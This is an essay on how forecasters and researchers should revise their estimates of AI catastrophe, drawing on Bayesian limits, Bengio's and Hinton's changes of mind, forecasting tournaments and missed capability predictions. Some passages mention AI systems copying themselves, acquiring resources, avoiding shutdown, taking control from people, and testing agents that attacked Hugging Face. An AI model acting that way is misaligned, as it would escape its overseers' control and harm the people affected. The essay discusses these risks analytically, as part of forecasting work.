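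Alexander dates transformers to 2017, nine years before he wrote. The formula he applies to that interval gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in about five years. Someone waiting for a new paradigm should therefore not assume they are safe for decades. Alexander adds that companies already have the computing power to scale up a new method quickly, whereas scaling up took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT.

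This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that whatever requires a new paradigm won't happen in their lifetime. The numbers depend on which breakthrough one counts from. Alexander's list also includes models that reason step by step, from 2024, and networks with several layers, from 1967. Counting from 2024 gives a 25% chance of a new paradigm within eight months, while counting from 1967 gives the same chance within about twenty years. The rule also gives no estimate of whether the next paradigm would be enough for AGI.

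A safety researcher can still use a rough estimate of this kind. Suppose a project on language models is worth 1 if they are still the leading method when its results matter, and 0.2 if something else has replaced them. A more general project is worth 0.6 in either case. With a 25% chance of replacement, the first project has an expected value of 0.8, so she should choose it. At 50%, the chance Alexander's dates imply for nine years from now, the two projects are equal in value. If she is preparing for systems further off than that, the general project is the better choice, even though she will have less evidence of whether it is working.

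## Changes of mind about AI risk that could have been foreseen

If a researcher thinks there is an even chance of a new AI paradigm within nine years, and already knows that seeing it at work will make her much more worried, she has a reason to be more worried today. Someone who follows Bayes' rule can't expect her credence to rise on average, because that would mean she is ignoring something she already knows.

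### Why today's credence is an average of later ones

Let H be the claim that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and let E be a piece of news that may or may not come next year. The laws of probability require that:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H if E) + P(not E) × P(H if not E)

The first product is the probability that H and E are both true, and the second is the probability that H is true and E is false. These are the only two ways H can be true, so the products add up to P(H). A Bayesian adopts P(H if E) or P(H if not E) as her new credence once she knows whether the news has come. The right-hand side is therefore the average of the credences she may have next year, weighted by how likely she is to have each.

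A researcher may know which way her credence in an AI catastrophe will probably move. Suppose it is 10%, and she thinks there is an 80% chance of news that would raise it to 12%. Her expected credence after learning whether the news has come must equal her current 10%, so it has to fall to 2% if the news doesn't come (0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2% = 10%). She will probably become more worried, but she can't move to 12% in advance, because the likely outcome would raise her credence by only 2 percentage points, while the unlikely one would lower it by 8.

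The same averaging limits how likely a large change can be. Let p be her credence now, and c the chance that it will ever reach some higher level q. If it does, stop the clock at that moment, when her credence is at least q. If it never does, her credence can't end below zero. The average is therefore at least c × q, and since it has to equal p:

c ≤ p/q

Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 1% probability should give at most a 50% chance that her estimate will ever reach 2%, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%. The same limit applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe gives safety a 0.01% probability, so she should give at most a 1% chance that her confidence in catastrophe will ever fall to 99%.

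Pruss (2023) proves in *Predictability of future credence changes* that a person who updates in separate steps can't be certain that her credence will ever be higher than it is now. He notes an exception, due to the philosopher Alan Hájek, for someone who learns continuously. In Hájek's example, a cable installer will come between 8 am and 4 pm, and is equally likely to come in the morning or the afternoon. Once a little of the morning has passed without him, the afternoon becomes more likely, so the customer can be sure that her credence in an afternoon visit will rise above 50%. But she can't be sure of a rise of any particular size. If all times are equally likely, her credence reaches two-thirds only if he hasn't come by 10 am, which has a 75% chance (0.5 divided by two-thirds).

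### People who became worried when GPT-4 appeared

In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith applied these limits to a reaction he had noticed in others and in himself. When a system such as GPT-4 comes out, many people who were not worried about AI risk try it and become much more worried, including some who had expected AI to get this good.

Whether a researcher's change of mind reveals a mistake depends on how much the evidence surprised her. If she gave evidence E a probability of e beforehand, seeing E can raise her credence in a claim from p to at most p/e. Suppose her credence in catastrophe was 5%. If she had given only a 10% chance to a system as good as GPT-4 by 2023, its arrival could have raised her credence to as much as 50%. If she had given it an 80% chance, its arrival could have justified at most 6.25%. Other unexpected news could justify a larger increase, and Carlsmith mentions experts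 signing letters of concern and leaving their jobs. But if only GPT-4 had changed, and she went from 5% to 30% over a system she had been expecting, she made a mistake, which may well have been the original 5%.

In Carlsmith's example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, which was then hypothetical, will be "scary smart". If it is, he will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. His estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But GPT-6 feels remote, so when he imagines a scary smart version he says only 20%, which gives him 18% overall. He would then make a bad bet, agreeing that if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, he will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 after a catastrophe. He expects to value the ticket at $20 in that case, but he will value it at $50.

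Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report he put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that people would build sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these implied that he would be about 92% confident of survival if such systems existed. He soon realised that he expected to be far more frightened than this implied if there were billions of machines better than people at science and strategy, and he more than doubled his estimate. By the p/q limit, he should have given that change less than a 50% chance in 2021.

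The same arithmetic applies to sceptics who are waiting for a particular sign. One might say that her credence in catastrophe will stay below 0.1% until a leading journal publishes the case for AI risk. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of that happening within ten years, and that it would raise her credence above 1%, her credence should already be above 0.1%. Carlsmith also discusses a sceptic who put the probability of catastrophe at one in five million. That person should think there is at most a one in 50,000 chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%.

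### Rivers and waterfalls

Carlsmith thinks evidence usually moves people towards the truth, so someone who considers catastrophe unlikely should generally expect to worry less over time. A sceptic who instead gets more worried with every new model should examine why this is happening.

Sometimes you should expect to become more worried about something that you think, and will go on thinking, probably won't happen. The AI researcher Katja Grace gave an example. You are in a boat, and you are 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't, a sign after one mile will say so. If there is, you think there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you. You therefore put your chance of dying at 8%, and there is an 80% chance that this will rise to 10% when no sign appears. Someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive this century, and that it carries a small risk, is in a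 similar position each time progress doesn't stall. But the missing sign justifies a rise of only two percentage points, so a jump to 50% would need some other reason.

One reader objected that evidence may lead a person steadily away from the truth. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a waterfall somewhere in the next ten miles, equally likely to be in any of them, and you can't see or hear it until you reach it. After nine miles without reaching it, your credence that there is a waterfall should be down to about 9%. If it is in the tenth mile, your credence moved further from the truth with each of the first nine miles, although you reasoned correctly throughout.

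Carlsmith's claim holds on average. If there is a waterfall, then after five miles there is a 50% chance that you have already reached it and your credence is 1, and a 50% chance that you haven't and your credence is one-third. The average is two-thirds, which is higher than the 50% you started with. But any one person ends up with only one of these credences, not the average. A researcher who expects AI to give no warning before it becomes dangerous can't take much comfort from years without warning signs.

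### How often small changes should come

The rule limits large changes, but it also implies that someone who will eventually learn the truth must revise their credence a lot in total. Thomas Kwa argues in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that much of this revision may come in small steps. His argument uses variance, the average squared distance from the mean. A credence that starts at 50% must end at 0 or 1, each 0.5 away, so the variance of the whole change is 0.5² = 0.25. If the expected change at each step is zero, whatever came before, the variances of the steps add up to the variance of the whole. A step of one percentage point contributes 0.01² = 0.0001, so reaching the truth takes 2,500 such steps on average, or nearly five a week over ten years. Starting from 20%, it would take 1,600.

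Another participant, Lawrence, replied that evidence need not arrive in equal steps. With steps of ten points, the average is only 25 steps. Suppose she thinks that catastrophe is equally likely at any time in the next ten years, or will never happen, and that there will be no warning. Her credence then falls by about a tenth of a point each week without a catastrophe, and moves by a whole point or more in a week only if the catastrophe happens.

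The two of them later agreed that the answer depends on how the evidence arrives. They noted that superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, make many small changes, and that their short-term forecasts get worse if someone rounds these into fewer, larger ones. But the two advise against trying to make a change every week. This seems right, since the rule fixes only the total variance, and a researcher who looks for a weekly change will find one in the news whether or not it matters.

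Swinging back and forth is harder to justify. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should see at most a two-thirds chance of ever reaching 30%. Once at 30%, she should see at most a seven-eighths chance of returning to 20%, because her credence in safety would have to rise from 70% to 80%. The chance of ten such round trips is below half a percent. Yet Carlsmith reports that on some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument strikes him as suspiciously specific. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of their evidence in mind at a time. If so, a researcher whose estimate depends on her mood would do better to average estimates she wrote down on several days than to report a single day's estimate.

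### What changed Bengio's mind

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, a longtime neural network researcher, describes how he changed his mind about AI risk. He recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. He understood the argument but carried on as before, because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably work so differently from current systems that nobody could yet design safety measures for it.

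When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he decided that such systems had more or less mastered language, which he calls "completely unexpected". He came to expect human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* gives his earlier range as 20 to 100 years.

Such a large change should require a surprise, because someone who gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years should have seen at most a one-in-nine chance that their estimate would ever rise to 90%. Bengio does report a surprise, so this part of his revision is consistent with the rule. He could perhaps have made some of it sooner. GPT-3 had been available since 2020, and by then, as Carlsmith notes, researchers had published evidence that networks improve predictably with size. Bengio himself thinks that the basic design had changed little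 by the time of GPT-4, apart from the use of more computing power and more or better data.

How soon AI arrives is also a different matter from how dangerous it will be. Bengio's FAQ separates the two by asking readers for four probabilities, all on the assumption that governments do nothing new:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
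- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell it to do something catastrophic.
- C: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then roughly:

A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D)

Suppose B and C are each 0.5 and D is 0.6. The part of the calculation after A is then 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, so raising A from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the risk from 3% to 15%. ChatGPT was mainly evidence about A. The other three probabilities are conditional on superhuman AI, so Bengio could have estimated them in 2019, when he had Russell's draft.

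His account suggests that he had not really done so. In 2023 he began to read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable, which had also been true in 2019. He says he had been "somehow looking the other way", and that it is painful for researchers to consider that their work may be destructive. He did have some new evidence about the danger, since AutoGPT had shown how easily someone could turn a chatbot into an agent that pursues goals on the internet. But he changed his mind partly because he gave an old argument the attention it had always deserved. He could have found this out in 2019 by asking how worried he would be if human-level AI were ten years away.

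Bengio also signed a public letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He defends acting before the evidence is in by citing a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would work and take precautions. Szilard's attitude is the better fit for deciding what to do, although Fermi's suits a scientist deciding what to claim.

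Bengio has since become more optimistic in one respect. In January he told Fortune (2026) that he had once had "no notion of how we could fix the problem", but was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. His reason was research on a "Scientist AI", which would not act as an autonomous agent, at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025. He could not have known in 2023 how that research would go, so this was a good reason to change his mind. However, he is judging his own project, and even if the design works, it will help only if companies use it.

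In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, he said that humanity was losing control of the technology and that "people like me have been expecting this for a long time" (*‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, The Straits Times). If he had expected it, the attack should have raised his credence in catastrophe only a little. He could consistently remain as alarmed as before about where companies were heading while becoming more hopeful that a safer route existed.

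### What changed Hinton's mind

Geoffrey Hinton, like Bengio, revised his view of when machines would become smarter than people. In May 2023 he told the *New York Times* that he used to think this was 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer did. He left Google that year so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI.

Bengio also had an argument about how capable such machines would be, which he credits to a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge the same month. It holds that a machine using only the principles of human intelligence would automatically surpass people because it runs on digital hardware. Many copies of a network can train on different data at once, then share what each has learned by exchanging their weights, which may number in the trillions. People have to share what they know through speech, at about 39 bits a second.

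Everyone in the field already knew that computers copy numbers exactly and exchange them quickly, but Hinton drew a new conclusion from these facts. His argument is a good reason to expect AI to continue past the human level. It gives no evidence about what such a system would aim at, so it can make catastrophe seem more likely only to someone who already thinks that very capable AI would be dangerous.

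In December 2024 Hinton put the risk that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). In November 2026 he was alarmed again when Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told a conference in Toronto that AI might take control from people within three years. Hinton said it was terrifying to hear that this could happen in the next 18 months, and that he would tell a meeting of government leaders. NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir* (2026) reports that Hinton's earlier remarks had been about AI surpassing human intelligence within ten years.

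Hinton was right to treat a well-informed colleague's shorter estimate as evidence. But in September Christiano had already put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years, so some of that evidence was two months old. In Toronto he put the odds at roughly even, but only if the laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. These figures also can't simply replace Hinton's, because losing control is not the same as extinction.

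Hinton has made a forecast that will test how well he follows the rule. In Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, he compares the Hugging Face attack to the partial nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and expects an AI "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027, something like a temporary failure of the financial or energy system. Suppose someone is 80% sure of this forecast and has a credence of 15% in eventual catastrophe. If the incident would raise that credence to 17%, reaching the end of 2027 without one should lower it to 7%. If they think the incident would raise it to 40%, their credence should already be at least 32%.

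### When thinking harder changes a mind

The rule describes a person who sees every consequence of what she knows, which no real person does. Suppose someone wants to know whether 9,991 is prime. About 27% of numbers of that size ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 are prime, so if she has only this to go on, she might reasonably have a credence of 0.27. When she notices that 97 × 103 = 9,991, her credence falls to zero, even though this already followed from the arithmetic she knew.

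She still had no reason beforehand to expect the calculation to lower her credence on average. In the discussion of Kwa's argument, one participant suggested a sensible weakening of the rule, under which a reasoner of limited ability need only allow for the patterns in her own beliefs that she can detect. Hinton can't be blamed for failing to foresee the result of an inference he had not made, though one can ask why he had not made it earlier. Bengio's case is harder to excuse, because he had read Russell's argument and found no fault with it, and needed only to imagine that human-level AI was near to foresee his change of mind.

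Some changes of mind correct a bad method. One writer raised his estimate of catastrophe from 3.38% to 17.42% over the year to 2026, and said that most of the rise did not come from new evidence. He had started from about 37.5% and cut it by more than a factor of ten to allow for reasons for doubt, such as the many failed predictions of the end of the world. He later thought he had given most of these reasons far too much weight. By the p/q limit, he should have given this rise at most a 19% chance, but he was right to correct the mistake once he found it.

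A change of mind prompted by seeing a system at work is harder to judge, because the experience can both inform and frighten. Carlsmith had expected language models to improve quickly, but was still taken aback when he tried a new one. He compares himself to a young soldier who truthfully says he expects the trenches to be horrible, then arrives and realizes he had not really taken that in. On this view, the frightened later self better understands what the earlier self predicted.

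People should not always defer to their later selves. Someone who is afraid of flying knows that he will think a crash much more likely once he is on board, and he should not adopt that estimate in advance. Carlsmith calls the decision whether to defer a judgement call. He trusts his later self about AI because that self will have seen more, and he says he would defer to it equally if it turned out to be calmer. The nervous passenger has accident statistics, which turbulence does not change. Nobody has such statistics for advanced AI, so a researcher has to look at what she learned from encountering the system. Bengio could point to a program that had mastered language when he had not expected it to. If she can point only to a feeling, and the system did what she had predicted, she should suspect either her earlier estimate or her present one.

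The rule doesn't show which of the two is wrong, and it gives her no reason to stay close to her old number. Suppose the sceptic who said one in five million sees new systems and comes to think the evidence supports 20%. By his earlier estimate, his chance of ever reaching 20% was one in a million, so he may be tempted to stop at 1% to be consistent. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and going to 20%. That advice is right if the old figure was little more than a way of saying "no".

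## What forecasts and structured debates show about disagreement over AI

Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, has brought together sceptics and pessimists about AI catastrophe to find out whether they learn anything by talking to each other. A sceptic might put the chance of catastrophe at one in five million, and a pessimist at one in five.

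### The tournament of 2022

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and similar threats. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, explains that participants made their own forecasts, then discussed and refined them in teams. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 yet, so for distant years FRI rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. It also gave prizes for good written arguments.

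These were the median forecasts at the end:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite the money offered for persuading others. Several later blamed the format. One couldn't recall ever having a written comment exchange that changed both people's views. Another had a dozen mostly anonymous teammates who often took more than a week to reply, and by then the participant had forgotten the question. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest another explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms their views when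 they don't expect embarrassing feedback soon.

The superforecasters and the experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do, and less about whether it would arrive. After the tournament, FRI asked some of them to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

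We shouldn't read too much into the exact figures. When FRI surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them was probably smaller, but nobody measured it.

Despite their disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various threats.

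### Eight weeks of looking for the cause

FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more conversation. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts concerned about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended some of the concerned experts. Others came through effective altruism, a movement in which many people take AI risk seriously. Over eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, and argued in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

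An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median probability of one from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had not necessarily persuaded the concerned group, since three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

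Misunderstanding does not seem to explain much of the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their views about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer would on average narrow the gap between their forecasts by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

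This result, which sounds poor for eight weeks' work, follows partly from the rule that today's credence must equal the average of possible later ones. Suppose a concerned participant is at 20% and a sceptic at 1%, and both think there is an even chance that METR will find these abilities. If it does, they will move to 30% and 1.8%. If it doesn't, they will move to 10% and 0.2%. The gap will be either 28.2 or 9.8 points, which averages to 19, the same as now. Two people can expect news to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely it is, or if it might reverse which of them has the higher credence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* notes that if a single question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

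The groups also had different cruxes. Concerned participants would learn most from progress in making AI systems safe, and sceptics from new lethal technologies or from AI visibly seeking power in harmful ways. AI's economic effects in the next few years, and progress in many of its abilities, were weak cruxes for both. Debating the latest test scores may therefore not change either side's mind about AI risk.

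The groups agreed about more than their headline figures suggest. The median sceptic saw a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant saw an 88% chance. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. They differed widely about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

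Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. This resembles Kuhn's account of scientists who weigh the same criteria differently. Evidence can still change such people's minds if they say beforehand what would count. The sceptics said they wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like some of what they asked for. It doesn't settle the METR question, which also covers self-copying and avoiding shutdown, but a sceptic from that group who read about the attack and didn't change her view at all should check what she wrote in 2023.

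Another highly informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Relying on peers in this way is reasonable if they will have noticed something new. But if everyone waits for everyone else, a whole group can keep its view after the evidence has changed.

Scholars in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in adversarial collaborations said that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated.

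### Disagreement among safety researchers

People who work on AI safety also disagree among themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI in 2024, reports interviews with 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a large language model with improvements, and four expected something quite different. Daniel Filan, one of the four, recalled that when the Go program AlphaGo was the exciting breakthrough, many people expected general AI to look like that. He suspected people were now making the same mistake with language models.

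Two of the seven said that researchers should concentrate on language models, regardless of how likely the models were to lead to human-level AI, because nobody can study a system that doesn't exist yet. This reason for working on language models is compatible with Filan's doubts.

Seven of the 17 accepted some version of the story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two rejected it. Alex Turner, one of the two who rejected it, made the same point as Barnett about AI systems not taking instructions too literally. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1%, but the chance of a permanent and extreme concentration of wealth and power at 5%. Nine complained that the field had relied too heavily on abstract argument. Evan Hubinger defended the older theoretical work because there had been no capable general models to experiment on, but said the best work was now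 all empirical. He had changed his view of what to work on as the available tools changed, without having to conclude that the earlier choice was wrong.

The interviewer was surprised by how much opposition the standard views met. But everyone interviewed already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available, so the interviews cannot show how common each view is.

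### How the forecasts have turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
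| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert on a newer panel also appears to be underestimating it.

In the same tournament, the superforecasters' expectation of slow change helped them on questions about green technology, so the results don't show that they generally expect too little change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.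 Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2022, respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, that date had moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. But the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% in both surveys.

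The 2023 survey also asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the answers should have been close to those for tasks, but the date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later. Because the date changed so much with the question, it is a weak guide to what any of the researchers believe.

In 2020, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected general AI in roughly 50 years. By the time of the FAR AI interviews, the median forecast on one such question was 2031. By 2026, the site's forecast was a year or two later than 2031, so newer information does not always move the expected date earlier.

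The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has also moved its forecasts later. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within about a year. Kokotajlo's own median was already 2028 when it came out, and by that November he was saying "around 2030". In December the group released a new version of its model that put full automation of programming several years later than the old one, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI systems that can speed up research but cannot yet do it alone.

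### Which predictions have failed

The AI Futures Project made some forecasts that people could check quickly. Its scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that programs would score 85% on a standard test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, but the best scores that summer were about ten points lower. The group later judged that measurable progress in 2025 was roughly two-thirds as fast as in the scenario. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI might be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, this was not true of the software industry, although he said it was true of many teams at his company.

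Those forecasts failed, but the central claim of *AI 2027*, that progress will become explosive once AI does most AI research, remains untested because nobody has yet reached that point. A year of rapid progress with people still in charge of the research does not confirm it, since someone who expects no explosion might predict the same.

Sceptics' predictions deserve the same scrutiny, and Yann LeCun made an unusually clear one in January 2022. He said that everyone knows an object on a table will move if you push the table, but that no text explains this. He concluded that even a far more powerful successor to GPT-3, trained on text, would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly, so the prediction was wrong, as was the premise that text does not contain this kind of knowledge.

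LeCun also had a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens is right is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate per token, e, is 0.001, the formula gives a 1,000-token answer a 37% chance of being right and a 5,000-token answer less than a 1% chance. Models that reason at length before answering often do better than models that reply at once, contrary to what the formula implies. The algebra is correct, but the auxiliary assumption that a model cannot detect a mistake and go back to correct it was false.

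LeCun still holds that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that machines need to learn how the world works from richer data such as video. He left Meta to start a company based on that view. No result so far shows whether his alternative works better, and his failed prediction about the table is only modest evidence against it.

François Chollet, a former Google engineer, published a set of visual puzzles called ARC in 2019. Each shows a few examples of a coloured grid being changed by a rule, which the solver has to work out. He argued that language models mostly recall patterns from their training and would do badly on puzzles they had not seen. He was right for five years, and GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, still solved only about 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which had learned to reason at length before answering, scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing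 power. Chollet called this a surprising and important advance and wrote that people would have to update their intuitions about AI. In 2025 he said he expected AGI in about five years, down from his earlier estimate of ten.

Chollet's response to o3 is a good example of how to revise a view. He had published a test, and he accepted the result and changed his predicted date. He kept the claim that simply making the older kind of model bigger would not have been enough, which the 5% score supports. He also still denies that a high score on ARC amounts to general intelligence. He had said this before o3, so he did not change his standard in response to the result. He has since made harder versions of the test, and models have improved quickly on those too.

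Gary Marcus's record is harder to score. His essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" came out in 2022, a year before GPT-4. Read as a forecast that progress was about to stall, it was badly wrong, but its claim that larger models would keep making things up has held up much better. He has since argued that models which write and run programs support his long-standing view that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic methods. He deserves some credit for recommending such hybrids in advance, but the networks in them contribute much more than he led readers to expect.

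Gary Marcus has made bets that others can check. In May 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would manage fewer than three of five tasks by the end of 2029, including cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and converting published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can verify. In a second bet, with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, Marcus wins unless AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Neither deadline has passed, so researchers should not yet count either bet for or against him, though they can track how many tasks remain.

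### From a missed forecast to a view of risk

LeCun has called the idea that AI threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous", while Marcus signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Two people can underestimate the same technology and still give opposite advice about it, so a missed forecast about capabilities is not enough to decide whom to believe about risk.

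A missed forecast about AI progress sometimes hardly changes how much risk a person should expect. FRI's median sceptic already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and put the risk at 0.12%. If all of that risk comes from the cases where powerful AI arrives, becoming certain that it will arrive raises the estimate only to 0.13%. A miss matters more when it suggests that the person has a habit of mind that also affects their view of risk.

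Suppose a minister relies on a forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1%. She thinks there is a 30% chance that this forecaster habitually underrates unprecedented change, in which case she would put the risk at 2%. Her estimate is therefore 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 0.1%, or 0.67%. Now she learns that the forecaster gave the Olympiad result a 2% chance. She thinks a forecaster with the habit had an 80% chance of making such a miss, and one without it a 40% chance, since most people missed it. The odds that the forecaster has the habit double from 3:7 to 6:7, or about 46%, and her estimate of the risk rises to just under 1%. She should take the miss seriously, but her estimate is still far below the concerned group's 20%. Further misses on other mathematics tests would add little, because they probably have the same cause.

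The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 questions with their views of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. Many of those questions were not about AI, so a good record on AI may still be informative about long-term risk. But neither camp can yet claim that the better forecasters are on its side.

### Capability and effect on society

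Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, think that both camps give too much weight to what AI can do in a test. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing a method from making useful products, and both from the slow process of people and institutions changing how they work. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. GPT-4 reportedly passed the bar exam, but a lawyer's job does not consist of answering exam questions. Hinton made a similar mistake in 2016 when he advised people to stop training radiologists. Programs did get much better at reading scans, but hospitals still needed radiologists.

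"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will matter about as much as electricity did, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. It expects the change to take decades, which would give people time to find problems and build defences. If this is right, someone can be repeatedly surprised by benchmark results and still be right about the pace of social change, and slow adoption by businesses does not show that the systems are weak.

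The argument is stronger for benefits than for harms. A hospital has to test a new system, train staff and worry about liability before patients benefit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and they did damage even though no institution had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that one break-in is far from a catastrophe, and that security teams learn from such attacks. But the delays they describe protect people only from dangers that arise through ordinary adoption.

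In November 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo and several of his colleagues. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until a much more capable system exists, and that such a system would not be a normal technology if it arrived in 2027. They also agreed that models might soon master most existing benchmarks and still fail at everyday tasks. Another record score would therefore do little to settle their disagreement. They would learn more from measuring how much faster AI research goes when AI does most of the work, and how readily companies and governments let AI act without supervision.
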